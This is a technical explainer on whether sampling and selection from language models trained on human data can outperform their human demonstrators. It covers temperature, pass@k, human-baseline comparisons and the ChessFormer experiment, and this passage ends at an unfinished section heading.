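# Can selecting from a model trained on human data produce better solutions than humans can?

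## Why would human training data cap what a model can do?

A large language model begins as a predictor of human writing. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text and code, mostly written by people, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next piece of text well. Programs that play chess or Go can start the same way, from records of human games. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor.

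Training a model to predict people's text, moves or code is called imitation learning, and those people are the model's demonstrators. Some imitators outperform their demonstrators, and a survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), calls it a common point of confusion how a mimic could match or outperform its expert. The reason to expect a cap is that training doesn't reward the model for doing better than its demonstrators, which seems to imply that it can at best equal them. Some proposals for safe AI rely on a similar idea when they try to keep a system's outputs close to ordinary human behaviour.

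### From prediction to a sample

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the words "I really like", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how the model is scored. The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.25 gives a score of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The average score over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces.

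A model reaches the lowest possible loss when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Suppose that 17 of every 100 programmers in the training data would solve a small exercise, adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. If answers count only as right or wrong, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.17 has an average loss of 0.46. A model that gives it a probability of 0.9 would solve the exercise far more often, but its average loss is 1.93. Further training would lower that probability towards 0.17.

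The programmers are invented, but the exercise is real. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They found that a single attempt at this exercise had a 0.17 probability of passing the tests.

A model's prior is the distribution over outputs that it has learned from data, before any filtering. To get an answer, a program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The prior's support is the set of outputs with non-zero probability. A language model's support is very wide because the last step of the calculation gives every token a non-zero probability. The tail consists of outputs with very low probability, and samplers often cut some of it off. Chen and colleagues, for instance, drew each token only from the most likely ones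 that together held 95% of the probability.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the distribution before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely outputs. In the exercise, suppose that 30 of the 100 programmers make the same mistake of forgetting about the positions, while the other 53 who get it wrong each make a different mistake. If we treat whole answers as single draws (real samplers apply temperature token by token), a temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer from 17% to about 23% and the shared mistake from 30% to about 72%. Near zero, the model produces the shared mistake every time. If the 83 wrong programmers had made 83 different mistakes, a temperature near zero would produce the right answer every time.

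### Drawing many samples and keeping one

Selection means drawing several outputs from the prior and keeping those that a selector scores highest. The selector can be a test suite, a proof checker, the result of a game, a learned reward model (a second network that predicts how good an output is) or a human judge. The simplest form is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the top one.

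Researchers use coverage, or pass@k, to measure what selection can choose from. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the chance that k independent samples include a solution as $1-(1-p)^k$, where p is the probability that a single sample solves the problem. Ten samples for the exercise above therefore have an 84% chance of including a correct answer. Chen and colleagues reported Codex's single-sample chances for that exercise and two others, and the other values in this table are calculated with the formula.

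| Exercise | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Decode text scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average of the three (pass@k) | 36% | 63% | 80% | nearly 100% |

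In practice, p must be estimated, and putting the estimate into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that k samples chosen at random from the 200 include at least one correct one.

A high pass@k shows that a model's samples often include a correct answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that more sampling raises the chance that a correct solution is available but doesn't ensure that it is selected. Selection made a large difference when Chen and colleagues gave 164 handwritten problems to a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. With one sample per problem, the model solved 37.7%. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when they kept the sample to which the model gave the highest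 average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when they kept one that passed the unit tests. The samples came from the same model each time, so nearly all of the increase from 44.5% to 77.5% came from the change in selection method. The 77.5% figure is generous, because the same tests were used to choose the programs and to grade them.

Selecting from many samples also works best at a higher temperature, which makes the samples more varied and so leaves more to choose from. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred.

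### The ceiling claim

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) set out the reasoning behind the ceiling in *Transcendence*. The people who produced the data had aims of their own, such as winning a game or answering a question, but the model is trained only to match the distribution of what they did. The loss doesn't score a winning move as better than a losing one, and if people often blunder in some position, a good predictor gives the blunder a high probability. By this argument, scale doesn't help, because a bigger model with more data also imitates the mistakes more exactly. A typical sample should then be about as good as a typical demonstrator's work.

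People who build game-playing programs have long argued that human training data can limit what a model can do. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote that even when human expert data is reliable, "it may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner". Their program, AlphaGo Zero, reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same point about agents that learn by watching an expert act. If the expert is flawed, even an agent that imitates it perfectly will be flawed.

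Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend the claim to language models. They write that imitating humans, on its own, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. For example, an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. Each advance required experiments on the world, and imitating the older texts more faithfully would not have produced it.

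People who speak of a ceiling can mean at least three things:

- An ordinary sample from the model is no better than the demonstrators.
- The best of many samples is no better than the demonstrators.
- No procedure built on the prior can do better than the demonstrators.

The argument from the loss strongly supports the claim about ordinary samples. Zhang and colleagues proved that if all the demonstrators face the same inputs and contribute equally, an unmodified perfect imitator cannot beat the best of them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in an experiment. They invented a world of fictional facts, simulated experts who each got a fixed share of them right, and trained a small language model on what the experts wrote. At a temperature of 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that share. But if people write mostly about what they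 know, the data on each topic come disproportionately from those who understand it, and an ordinary sample can be better across all topics than any one person.

The claim about the best of many samples also assumes that the samples hardly vary in quality, and the table shows how wrong that can be. In this literature, surpassing the demonstrators commonly means scoring higher than the best single demonstrator on the same test. By that standard, a hundred samples and a test suite that together solve 80% of such exercises would beat a programmer who solves 60% alone, even if a person could have written every correct program. A fair objection is that best-of-n may only match a crowd, since ten independent programmers, each with a 17% chance of solving an exercise, would also produce a right answer 84% of the time.

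A model trained on human data can in principle produce a solution better than anything a demonstrator would write, because it gives some probability to a wide range of answers. But finding one may take too many draws. An answer with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear once, so a one-in-a-billion answer takes about a billion draws, and the selector still has to identify it.

The claim that human training data caps every procedure is logically the weakest. With unlimited samples and a perfect checker, a search could find any answer that the model gives a nonzero probability, even if the samples were random typing. The claim can only be defended on practical grounds, either because the search takes too much computation or because there is no good checker. Silver and colleagues did not hold this view in 2017. Their remark is about how a system is trained, and the same paper reports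 that looking ahead usually selects much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities do.

Another argument for a broad ceiling is that if a model only recombines patterns it has seen, those patterns limit what it can do. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tested this with a task that such interpolation provably cannot solve, and a standard transformer (the type of network behind language models) solved it. The result removes one reason to think the architecture imposes a ceiling, but it doesn't show how often large language models trained on human text go beyond interpolation.

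### Ways past the ceiling

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, derived five mechanisms by which an imitator could outperform people. He found little clear evidence at the time that any imitator had done so, partly because many benchmarks treated human answers as correct and so could not show a model doing better. Most of the mechanisms follow one of two routes.

One way a model can do better than the people it learned from is by averaging out their errors. People's answers vary, and the error of their average is never larger than the average of their errors. Aggregation picks the most common answer among demonstrators or samples, with no outside check, and sampling at a low temperature has a similar effect. Aggregation fails when many people make the same mistake, as in the invented example of a slip.

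A model might also exceed the people it learned from by combining their knowledge. It can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, and it may be able to connect facts even when no one person knew them all. Cunningham also raises the possibility that a model could learn a regularity that its sources missed. For example, a model trained on records of astronomical observations might predict new ones from a cycle that none of the observers had noticed.

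Selection with an outside check differs from both because it brings in information that may not be in the human data. A test suite or proof checker can reject an answer that most people would give and accept one that almost nobody would. Tree search applies the same idea at every step of a game, without waiting for a finished output. It uses a policy, a probability distribution over next moves, and a value function, which estimates who will win from a position. The program looks ahead along moves that the policy rates as likely, scores the resulting positions, and searches more along the lines that score well.

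Selection is less certain to work when a human does the judging. Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human judgement usually imposes its own limit, because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Cunningham's point about tacit knowledge makes this limit less strict, since people often recognise good work that they could not produce. He cites a model trained on human ratings, whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he doubts that the human writers were aiming for the qualities the raters scored. If both are right, human selection can yield better work than people can produce, as long as people can recognise that it is better.

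### Selection and training by reward

Selection doesn't change the model's weights. After a hundred samples and a test run, the chance that the next sample solves the exercise is still 17%, and the next problem takes another hundred samples. Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If it works, that chance rises, and a single sample may be enough.

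*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide, distinguishes training against a learned judge of human preferences from training against a program, such as a unit test. The same test can select among a model's outputs or provide the reward for training it, and training can also use the results of selection. AlphaGo Zero, for example, searched for a strong move, adjusted its network to bring its raw probabilities closer to the search result, and then searched again with the updated network.

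Commercial language models have usually had reward training in addition to pretraining on human data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reward training as a second stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A success by such a model is therefore weak evidence about what selecting from a model trained only on human data can produce. Samples taken from the pretrained model before reward training are better evidence.

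## Better than which humans?

To say that a model does better than humans, researchers need a human baseline, which is the person, group or record whose score they compare with the model's. When people call a system superhuman, their baseline may be lower than the best single demonstrator's score or much higher, so the same model score can beat one baseline but not another.

### Six baselines

The lowest bar is the average demonstrator, and an ordinary sample from a good imitator should score about as well. A higher bar is the best single demonstrator, the person with the highest score over the whole test. A panel can do better than that person by sending each question to the right specialist. In a vote, all the demonstrators answer every question and the most common answer is chosen. The best living expert may have contributed nothing to the training data, so a chess model that learned only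 from weak players could outplay all of them and still lose to any master. The best published result is usually the highest bar, because it may have taken the strongest people in a field many years.

Suppose a test draws equally on three fields, and three specialists each score 90% in their own field and 30% in the other two, for an average of 50%. A model trained on their demonstrations that scores 70% in every field beats each specialist by 20 points on the whole test. But it scores 20 points lower than each specialist in that person's own field, and a panel that sent every question to the right specialist would score 90%.

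The vote is harder to rank. If the three answer independently, never make the same mistake, and settle three-way splits at random, their vote scores about 63%. If those who are wrong always give the same wrong answer, the two non-specialists often outvote the specialist and the vote's score drops to 47%, lower than any of the three scores alone. The rising order of the baselines is therefore only a rough guide.

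A mathematics competition produced a similar split, with an AI model beating the average human team but not the best one. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a contest at MIT in which about forty strong students and experts, divided into eight teams, had 4.5 hours and internet access to answer 23 questions from Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, solved five questions, while the average team solved 4.4 and the best team solved six. Together, the teams solved eight different questions.

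None of those teams had a specialist in all four of the advanced fields, so the average team's score understates what the right specialists could do. Counting a question as solved if any team solved it overstates human performance, because it gives people up to eight attempts and the model one. Epoch AI estimated that human performance on the competition was between the two, at about 20–30%. Models have since become much better. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest tier of a version of FrontierMath corrected after an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems.

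The choice between one person and a team also matters in medicine. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the solver asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. Their best system reached 85.5% accuracy. On the 56 most recent cases, 21 generalist physicians averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. But a generalist would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with a single physician or a hospital-like team.

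Earlier medical studies did include specialists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covered work published up to June 2024. In it, AI models were about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. Those models are far behind current ones, but the result still shows how the same systems could be "as good as doctors" or clearly worse, depending on which doctors they were compared with.

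### What can distort a comparison

**Time and compute.** On FrontierMath, o4-mini took about 5–20 minutes per problem. Human participants who answered a survey spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and Epoch AI thought that more time might have raised the human scores substantially. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares a model's single response with the mean score of olympiad contestants and the mean score of gold medallists. The contestants had five hours for three tasks.

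*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing experiments, controls these conditions more tightly. At least two paid experts attempt each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the system under test, and the better attempt becomes the baseline. The assistant makes the comparison fairer, but the baseline then measures people working with AI rather than people alone. The same applies to *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents. Two people attempted each task and could use Claude Opus 4.8, and the stronger of the two beat the automated system on most tasks.

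**Number of attempts.** In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs. The two runs together solved eight, which raised the score from 13% to 17% with no change in the model. Selection makes this effect much larger, because best-of-n can give a model hundreds of attempts. Those attempts should count when judging what a whole procedure can produce, but a test of whether the model is more skilled than a person should give the person the same number of tries and the same checker.

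**Ratings.** Chess and Go players often compare strength by Elo rating, which predicts A's expected score against B as

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A 200-point rating lead predicts a score of about 76%. Only the difference matters, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would leave every prediction unchanged. A rating of 2,800 among programs therefore may not mean the same strength as 2,800 among people unless the two groups have played each other often. People also usually lose more strength than programs do when the clock is short, so a program's rating from fast games can overstate how well it would do against the same people in slow games.

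A model can score well by recalling an answer from its training data, but that doesn't show it can surpass the demonstrators, because one of them wrote the answer. The 56 cases that the physicians attempted were a check on this. Most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, and Nori and colleagues found that their system did about as well on them as on the older cases. But because the cases were online, the physicians had to work without the search engines and reference sites they would use in practice, which put them at a disadvantage.

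**Small or badly paid human samples.** The most detailed figures come from *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), which examined the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems outscored humans on six, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The human score of 89% on BoolQ came from 100 questions, 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is larger than the 3.4-point lead held by the best of the leading systems.

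Pay for the human participants ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks the rate was unknown. "Human performance" on SuperGLUE also mixed two quite different baselines. It was usually a majority vote, but in one task it was the average of individual scores. Better incentives alone may not change much. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions with and without a chatbot, paying for correct answers raised mean accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons, but only a little.

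The choice of human sample can also make people look too strong. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) took its human times from the five fastest solvers of each problem on a puzzle website. That leaves out nearly everyone, and some of the fastest solvers may have used AI.

### Attempts to set a standard

These faults are common. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues documented small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), who cite the review in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose rating each question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it. The question's level would be $-\log_B p$, so if B is 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. This scale would make scores on different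 tests comparable, but nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so they use a language model to estimate p from the results of narrower groups.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They take the same unpublished tests as the system, with the same instructions and tools, and the result is a percentile. This suits questions about general ability, but it is a weak test of whether a model surpasses its demonstrators in a specialised subject, where it could outscore 99% of adults and still be worse than most of the people who wrote its training data.

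Burnell and colleagues also point out that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify, which is a problem for any claim about the best single demonstrator. Testing more people tends to raise the maximum, and the top score usually reflects luck as well as skill. The 21 physicians completed about 36 cases each. If every physician had the same 20% chance of solving any case, the best score would typically have been about a third through luck alone. The best physician's actual score of 41% probably overstates their ability somewhat, but the AI system's lead is far too large for this to matter.

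Better reporting would at least let readers judge such things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

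### Superhuman by how much?

In Go, the gap in strength between two players can be measured by the head start the weaker one needs. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games in Seoul against KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, he won the last game by 11.5 points.

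Shin had a two-stone handicap, so he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. He had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report from Guangzhou, says that KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. In an even game, the player who moves second receives about 7.5 points in compensation, but here KataGo received half a point. In an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse put Shin's total head start at about 18 points.

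Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes these terms as meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, since people can no longer compete with the best programs in even games. The result was still a surprise. Morse told Lantz that FineArt, another top program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time.

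The conditions probably explain part of the difference. The FineArt games allow each side a minute per move, so the professionals have far less time than Shin did. Morse also believes that KataGo's mode for handicap games was off or turned down. Lee Se-dol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, described a similar effect of time limits in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. He had lost to an AI even with two stones, but later barely won when he had unlimited time and it had 20 seconds.

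Subtracting the handicap does not reliably show how an even game would have gone, because a player with a large lead can give up points on purpose to make the position simpler. In the last game Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only seven points, about as much as the normal compensation for moving second. Morse noticed this but thinks Shin gave up points to simplify, and doubts that Shin could have kept an even game that close.

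KataGo is superhuman in an even game, but the best living expert can beat it with a two-stone handicap and plenty of time. Three games are too few to measure the margin more precisely, because if the two were evenly matched at that handicap, Shin would score at least this well half the time.

The baselines for the three specialists and their mixed test are below. The last two have no score in this example because they depend on people outside the group.

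| Baseline | Score in the example | What beating it means |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | 50% | The model is better than a typical person it learned from |
| Best single demonstrator | 50% | The model surpasses its demonstrators |
| Right specialist for each question | 90% | The model is better than a panel of demonstrators working in their own fields |
| Vote of all demonstrators | 47–63% | The model is better than simple aggregation of the demonstrators' answers |
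| Best living expert | – | The model is superhuman in the sense usual in chess and Go |
| Best published result | – | The model's result is better than any that people have published |

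## How can a model that imitates many people do better than any of them?

A model can beat its best demonstrator without a checker or training by reward, as long as the demonstrators' mistakes differ enough. It only needs to be sampled at a lower temperature, which makes it give the answer its demonstrators would give most often. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this succeeds and tested it in chess. One of their models, trained only on games by players rated 1000 or below, reached a rating of about 1450.

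### Why exact imitation earns the average

Suppose that k people face the same questions and contribute equally to the training data. Zhang and colleagues call them experts, however weak they are. Given a question x, person i gives the answer y with probability $f_i(y|x)$. The share of each answer in the data is then a mixture, the average of these probabilities:

$$\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

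A reward r(x, y) scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward R(f) is the average score of someone who draws answers with the probabilities f, averaged over all the test questions and the answers they might draw.

Training pushes the model towards the mixture. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, the match is exact, and the model's expected reward is

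$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

The equality holds because sampling from the mixture is the same as picking one of the people at random and giving that person's answer. The inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term. If three people score 30%, 50% and 70%, a model that imitates them perfectly scores 50%.

### What a lower temperature changes

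At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues showed that the model beats every demonstrator at all temperatures below some threshold if and only if it beats them all at zero. So whether a low temperature works depends on how often the most popular answer is right.

The simplest case is one careless demonstrator. Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves, only one of which is right. The player deliberately chooses the right move 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all 30. The player therefore makes the right move 13% of the time and each wrong move 3% of the time. An imitator has the same odds at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of zero it is right every time. The proof covers any player who does even slightly better than random guessing, provided the errors are spread evenly.

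Ten specialists can produce the same numbers. Each knows the right answer in one field and guesses at random among 30 answers in the other nine. On any question, the right answer then has a probability of 13% and each wrong answer 3%. On a test that covers the fields equally, each specialist scores 13% and the imitator at zero temperature scores 100%. The imitator can only beat every specialist if the test covers at least two fields, because on a single field that field's specialist also scores 100%.

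People's mistakes are rarely random, since people tend to repeat the same ones. Averaging can still remove these mistakes if they differ from person to person. Suppose that two players each find the right move 40% of the time. The rest of the time, each always makes the same mistake, but their mistakes differ. At zero temperature, an imitator of either player alone would be wrong every time. In an equal mixture of the two, the right move has a probability of 40% and each mistake has 30%, so an imitator of both would be right every time.

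Zhang and colleagues illustrated the idea with a similar pair. They also simulated five demonstrators, each using a slightly wrong rule to sort data into ten classes. A model trained to imitate them did better than the best of the five when the temperature was low and the rules differed enough from each other.

Lowering the temperature can also make a model perform worse. The table below shows a position in which the right move has a probability of 0.4. When mistakes are scattered, six wrong moves have a probability of 0.1 each. When a mistake is shared, one wrong move has a probability of 0.5 and another has 0.1.

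| Temperature | Right move, scattered mistakes | Right move, shared mistake | Scattered mistakes, Zhang and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% | 23% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 10% | 77% |
| Limit at zero | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is there because the paper's theory uses $e^{p/T}$ in place of the usual $p^{1/T}$. This version changes the distribution even at a temperature of 1, where it lowers the right move's probability from 40% to 18%. Both formulas put all the probability on the most likely answer as the temperature approaches zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit, so the results hold for the usual formula too. In describing their experiments, Zhang and colleagues call a temperature of 1 the original distribution, which fits the usual formula.

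### The link to voting

The most likely answer under the mixture is the one that would win a vote among the demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a beginner playing chess in front of an auditorium of players rated 1000, who all shout out a move at every turn. Each player blunders now and then, but they seldom all blunder at once, so a beginner who always plays the most popular move should do better than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this majority voting, though it is strictly a plurality vote, since a move can win with 40% of the votes.

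The mathematics of such votes goes back to a 1785 theorem by the French philosopher Condorcet. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that it applies to a choice between two options. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their successes are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

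Chess positions usually offer more than two moves, and players may find the best one less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to cover such cases. If each independent voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option's chance of winning the vote approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. In their example, each voter has a 35% chance of choosing the right option, a 20% chance of choosing one wrong option and a 15% chance of choosing each of three others. The right option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

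A group needs many more voters to choose the right answer reliably when a wrong one is nearly as popular. If each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the two wrong ones, List and Goodin calculate that 101 voters get the right answer only 69% of the time, and that it takes about a thousand to reach 97%. A model trained on games by a very large number of players has the advantage of a large electorate, at least in positions that come up often.

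The weakest assumption is that voters choose independently. Two players who have never met may fall into the same trap because they learned from the same book, or because the trap tempts anyone at their level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such common causes make votes correlated even when no voter influences another. One way to address this is to consider each board position separately, since two strangers' choices in a given position may be close to independent. But then the right move has to be the most popular one in that position, and in some positions it won't be. Adding voters in those positions makes the wrong result more certain.

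Suppose that, of the table's two cases, scattered mistakes occur in 70% of positions and the shared mistake in the other 30%. If demonstrators find the right move 40% of the time in both cases, they score 40% overall. A model that imitates them also scores 40% at a temperature of 1, but it scores 70% at a temperature of zero. Adding more players of the same kind would not raise the score above 70%. In general, the score at zero temperature is the share of questions on which the most popular answer is right.

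### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues took human games from Lichess, a free chess website whose database holds about a billion games from January to October 2023. They made three training sets by capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 and 1500, and trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each. They named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500 after the caps.

The models learned to predict the next character in chess games written as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included the moves and the result of each game but no ratings. The models received neither the rules of chess nor a picture of the board, so they had to infer the positions of the pieces from the moves.

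Zhang and colleagues rated each ChessFormer from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, with 100 games at each of three weakened levels. They had first rated those levels on the Lichess scale, at about 1552, 1842 and 2142, by having them play several hundred games against bots trained to imitate people.

Stockfish's weak levels vary their play, so 100 games against them can differ even though a model at near-zero temperature almost always picks the same move in the same position. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess language models, explains that Stockfish adds random errors to the scores of its candidate moves, with larger errors at lower levels.

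At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of roughly 1450–1500 in Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating. By the Elo formula, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them, so ChessFormer 1000 was far stronger than the best player in its data. It was still only about as strong as the average Lichess player, who is rated around 1500. ChessFormer 1500 only matched the players it had learned from.

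Part of the model's lead over people could come from having no clock, since people often play in a hurry. But that can't explain the effect of temperature, because the model had no clock at any temperature. ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 played above the rating caps on their training data only when the temperature was low, as the theory predicts.

The experiment also departs from the theory, which assumes that every demonstrator has some probability of giving each answer to each question. After about move 15, nearly every chess position is new, so there are no past votes to count, and the model has to use similar positions to estimate how its players would have voted. Zhang and colleagues mapped the network's internal activity and found that it separated positions in which the game was already decided from balanced ones, which suggests that the network can apply knowledge from one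 position to another.

The other difference arises because the model writes moves one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players would move the queen to d4, 30% a knight to f3 and 30% a knight to c3. The queen move would win a vote on whole moves. But 60% of players would move a knight, and knight moves start with N, so a model at near-zero temperature writes N first and moves a knight. The chess result therefore supports the general idea of voting more than it supports the exact theorem.

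### Which moves improved

To find out where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. For every move it made, they also sampled 100 moves from the model in the same position at a temperature of 1, about 382,000 in all. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Gain over temperature 1 | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
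|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | – | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 points | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 points | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

The gain of 2.15 percentage points is the average for a single move, and the model made about 38 moves per game, so these gains could add up to a difference of 450 rating points. The temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few it raised the chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

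Weak players tend to make reasonable moves for a while and then blunder badly. In one of the paper's examples, the queen can take a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next turn. At a temperature of 1, the model sometimes makes one of these captures, while at a low temperature it takes a pawn with check instead. Lowering the temperature made the model play like an average player who blunders less, and even at the lowest temperature about 70% of its moves differed from Stockfish's first choice.

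Lowering the temperature may also help in a way that these figures don't measure. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post by the researcher Adam Karvonen, describes a similar chess model that had learned to estimate the skill of the players in a game. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 89% accuracy, compared with 66% for an untrained network.

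A model that does this will tend to predict weaker moves after a blunder than after a start without mistakes, so avoiding one blunder could improve the moves that follow. The 2.15-point figure can't include this benefit, because it comes from comparing moves made from the same positions, all taken from low-temperature games.

### Could fewer illegal moves explain it?

A ChessFormer can output illegal moves. If it did so often at a temperature of 1 but rarely near zero, lowering the temperature could raise its rating without improving its choice among legal moves. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened at each temperature, but other evidence suggests that illegal moves explain very little of the gain.

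Illegal moves alone could account for the rise in best-move accuracy from 22.6% to 29.6% only if about 24% of ChessFormer 1000's moves at a temperature of 1 were illegal. That is over a hundred times the rate Karvonen (2024) found in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained a chess model of the same size on the same kind of text, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Zhang and colleagues built on his code.

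The rules of the test also favoured higher temperatures. A model lost the game only if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 1 the tries differ, so at least one will usually be legal. Near zero they are almost identical, so a model whose most probable move is illegal will repeat it five times and lose.

Low temperature doesn't reliably prevent illegal moves either. According to the documentation for *chessLLM*, a hobbyist's model with 94 million parameters, games at zero temperature lasted 39 half-moves on average, against about 56 at a temperature of 0.7. Every failure at zero temperature was a piece moving to a square it couldn't reach. This is weak evidence, because the 54 games at zero temperature were repeats of about two distinct games, but it goes against the idea that a lower temperature helps mainly by keeping moves legal.

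### Why didn't the 1500 model improve?

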